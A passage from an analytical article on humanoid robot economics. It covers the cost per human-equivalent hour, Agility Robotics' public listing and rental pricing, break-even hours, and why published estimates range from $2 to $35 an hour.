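| Price halves, or working life doubles | $28 |
| Output doubles to a person's level | $19 |
| Output halves to a quarter of a person's | $76 |

A robot's output relative to a person's matters most, because every other cost is divided by it to get the cost per hour of work. A robot that was free to buy but had half a person's output would still cost $18 per hour of human-equivalent work, only a dollar less than a $100,000 robot that matched a person's output.

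The other assumptions could easily be too optimistic. Supervision at $6 an hour means that one person paid $30 an hour looks after five robots. If each robot made 90 picks an hour and failed at 4% of them, that person would have to deal with a failure about every three minutes. The $3 an hour for upkeep would not cover delicate hands. A pair of Unitree's Dex5-S hands costs $13,000, so if they lasted 1,000 hours they would add $13 an hour. Direct control by a general-purpose model would add $230 an hour in fees, far more than any of the other costs.

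The number of hours a robot works each year is the other large uncertainty. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) gives the example of a $90,000 robot that lasts five years. At 2,000 hours a year, the machine costs $9 an hour. At 1,000 hours, it costs $18, because an idle robot still ages and its owner still has to pay for it.

### Agility's accounts

Agility Robotics completed its merger with a listed shell company on 4 November 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The deal and related financing raised about $465 million before expenses, including $201 million from a group of investors led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*). Agility had expected more than $620 million when it announced the merger, according to The Robot Report.

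To list its shares, Agility had to disclose figures that private robot makers keep to themselves. According to Minevich, it reported sales of $1.78 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140.2 million. Its Digit humanoids had worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, equivalent to about 33 years of full-time work by one person at 2,000 hours a year. That is a respectable record for a humanoid but very little labour for the warehouse industry. Digit had also moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO by the end of 2025. A person moving one tote a minute would need about 1,700 hours to do the same, less than a year of full-time work.

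The sales figure of $1.78 million also shows how far production fell behind earlier plans. Fortune (2024) reported that Agility would build hundreds of Digit robots and then thousands the following year. At the company's new rental price, $1.78 million would rent about 17 robots for a year.

The venture capital firm Dynamo puts that price at $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus about $25,000 for installation, or $535,000 over five years. Minevich gives a lower five-year total of roughly $400,000 from Agility's cost model, which is probably for a robot that the customer buys. Agility puts the full cost of a worker at $30 an hour.

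| Hours worked per year | $400,000, human output | $535,000, human output | $400,000, half output | $535,000, half output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $40 | $54 | $80 | $107 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20 | $27 | $40 | $54 |
| 7,000 (19 hours every day) | $11 | $15 | $23 | $31 |

If the robots match a human's output, the $400,000 robot becomes cheaper than a $30-an-hour worker once it runs for about 2,700 hours a year, and the rented robot after about 3,600. Dynamo sets a higher threshold of 330 hours a month, or nearly 4,000 a year, apparently because it assumes cheaper labour.

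The half-output columns are closer to current performance. JPMorgan estimates that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker, Minevich reports. At that rate, a rented Digit would have to work nearly 20 hours a day, every day of the year, to break even. The new model, Digit 5, can in theory come close to those hours, since it charges for nine minutes after every 90 minutes of work. But few warehouses have the same simple task to do at all hours, and the calculation leaves no time for repairs.

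One customer has agreed to rent 1,000 of Agility's Digit 5 robots for three years, for $300 million. Black contrasts the annual rent of about $100,000 per robot with the $125,000 that Agility spent on materials for each previous-generation Digit. Over three years, however, the rent comes to more than twice that amount, although it also has to cover assembly, maintenance and support.

The order is weaker evidence of demand than its size suggests. It depends on Agility meeting milestones, and Dynamo notes that the customer also receives warrants (rights to buy Agility's shares) in proportion to the size of its order. A customer that expects to profit from the shares may accept a robot that doesn't yet pay for itself. Deliveries of Digit 5 begin in the first half of 2027. Agility's Oregon factory could build the whole order in little more than a month if it reached its designed rate of 10,000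 a year.

### Prices, and the claims of $2 to $35 an hour

| Robot | Price or cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree's cheapest humanoids | Under $10,000 | A robot for research and display that can carry almost nothing |
| 1X Neo | $20,000 | A home robot, with remote operators for chores it doesn't know |
| AgiBot, average in first half of 2026 | About $31,000 | Company revenue divided by robots shipped, including small models for shows |
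| Typical prototypes, 2025 | $150,000–500,000 | Cost of the product |
| Agility Digit 5, rented | $535,000 over five years | Robot, installation, software and maintenance |

The prototype range and the description of Unitree's robots come from McKinsey. It estimates that the cost of a humanoid has to fall to $20,000–50,000 before humanoids can compete with human labour across mainstream industries. In the example above, at half human output, a price of $50,000 gives a cost of $28 an hour, just below Agility's figure of $30 an hour for a worker, and a price of $20,000 gives $22 an hour.

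Prices should fall as output grows. If each doubling of the total number built cut Agility's materials cost per robot by 20%, a plausible rate for a manufactured product, the cost would fall from $125,000 to about $51,000 after four doublings. By then, Agility would have built 16 times as many robots as it has so far. McKinsey also expects savings from simpler designs, such as identical sealed joints and no more sensors than the job requires.

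A low price can't make up for low output, though. Suppose a $10,000 robot works for 10,000 hours with the same upkeep and supervision, but does only a tenth as much work per hour as a person. Its work costs $100 per human-equivalent hour, compared with the $38 for a robot ten times the price.

The same formula explains most of the disagreement between published estimates. The consulting firm Roland Berger's $2 an hour covers energy, software, network costs and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. JPMorgan's $10 to $12 is close to what Minevich gets by adding the purchase price. Early industrial users have reported more than $35. All three figures could describe the same robot. Running costs of $2 plus $10 for the purchase come to $12 an hour. Supervision at $6 raises that to $18, and if the robot produces half as much as a person, matching an hour of human work costs $36.

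The highest figure is therefore the best guide for an employer deciding whether to buy a robot today. The $2 figure would be useful only to someone who already owned a robot that needed no supervision and worked as fast as a person. Minevich and his co-author, the venture capitalist Navin Chaddha, invest in the field and argue that companies should sell work instead of robots, so they have an interest in how buyers think about these costs. Their arithmetic is still sound, and it makes robots look less attractive than an investor might like.

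### Would anyone buy a million?

If buyers took a million robots in the same proportions as in the first half of 2026, more than 600,000 would go to entertainment, research and data collection, and about 180,000 to factories and warehouses. Entertainment, research and data collection could hardly absorb that many. AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), and selling 600,000 would take about 600 customers of that size. Laboratories need only a few robots each. Companies that collect training data could buy far more, but only while investors keep funding them.

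UBTech's third-quarter growth also came partly from this kind of demand. Infox.ru, summarising Counterpoint, attributes the growth to a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint says humanoids in factories, warehouses and logistics are still mostly experiments. He expects wider use there in the first half of 2027, led by logistics operators, electronics makers and car companies. Counterpoint thinks service and industrial work will overtake entertainment and data collection within five years, which would be too late for a million-robot market in 2028.

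Black notes that American industry has installed about 37,000 industrial robots a year over the past five years. Those machines are faster and more reliable than any humanoid, so a million humanoids a year would probably exceed demand at their current ability. If humanoids got more done per hour, demand could rise quickly, because the work of both existing and new robots would cost less.

Cheaper robots would help less than their prices in the table imply. At AgiBot's average price of $31,000, a robot with half a person's output would cost about $24 an hour in the example above, compared with $30 for an American worker. But many of AgiBot's robots are small models that could not do half a warehouse worker's job, and the import ban keeps Chinese robots out of the American market. Wages are also lower in China, where the robots are cheapest, so replacing a worker there would save less.
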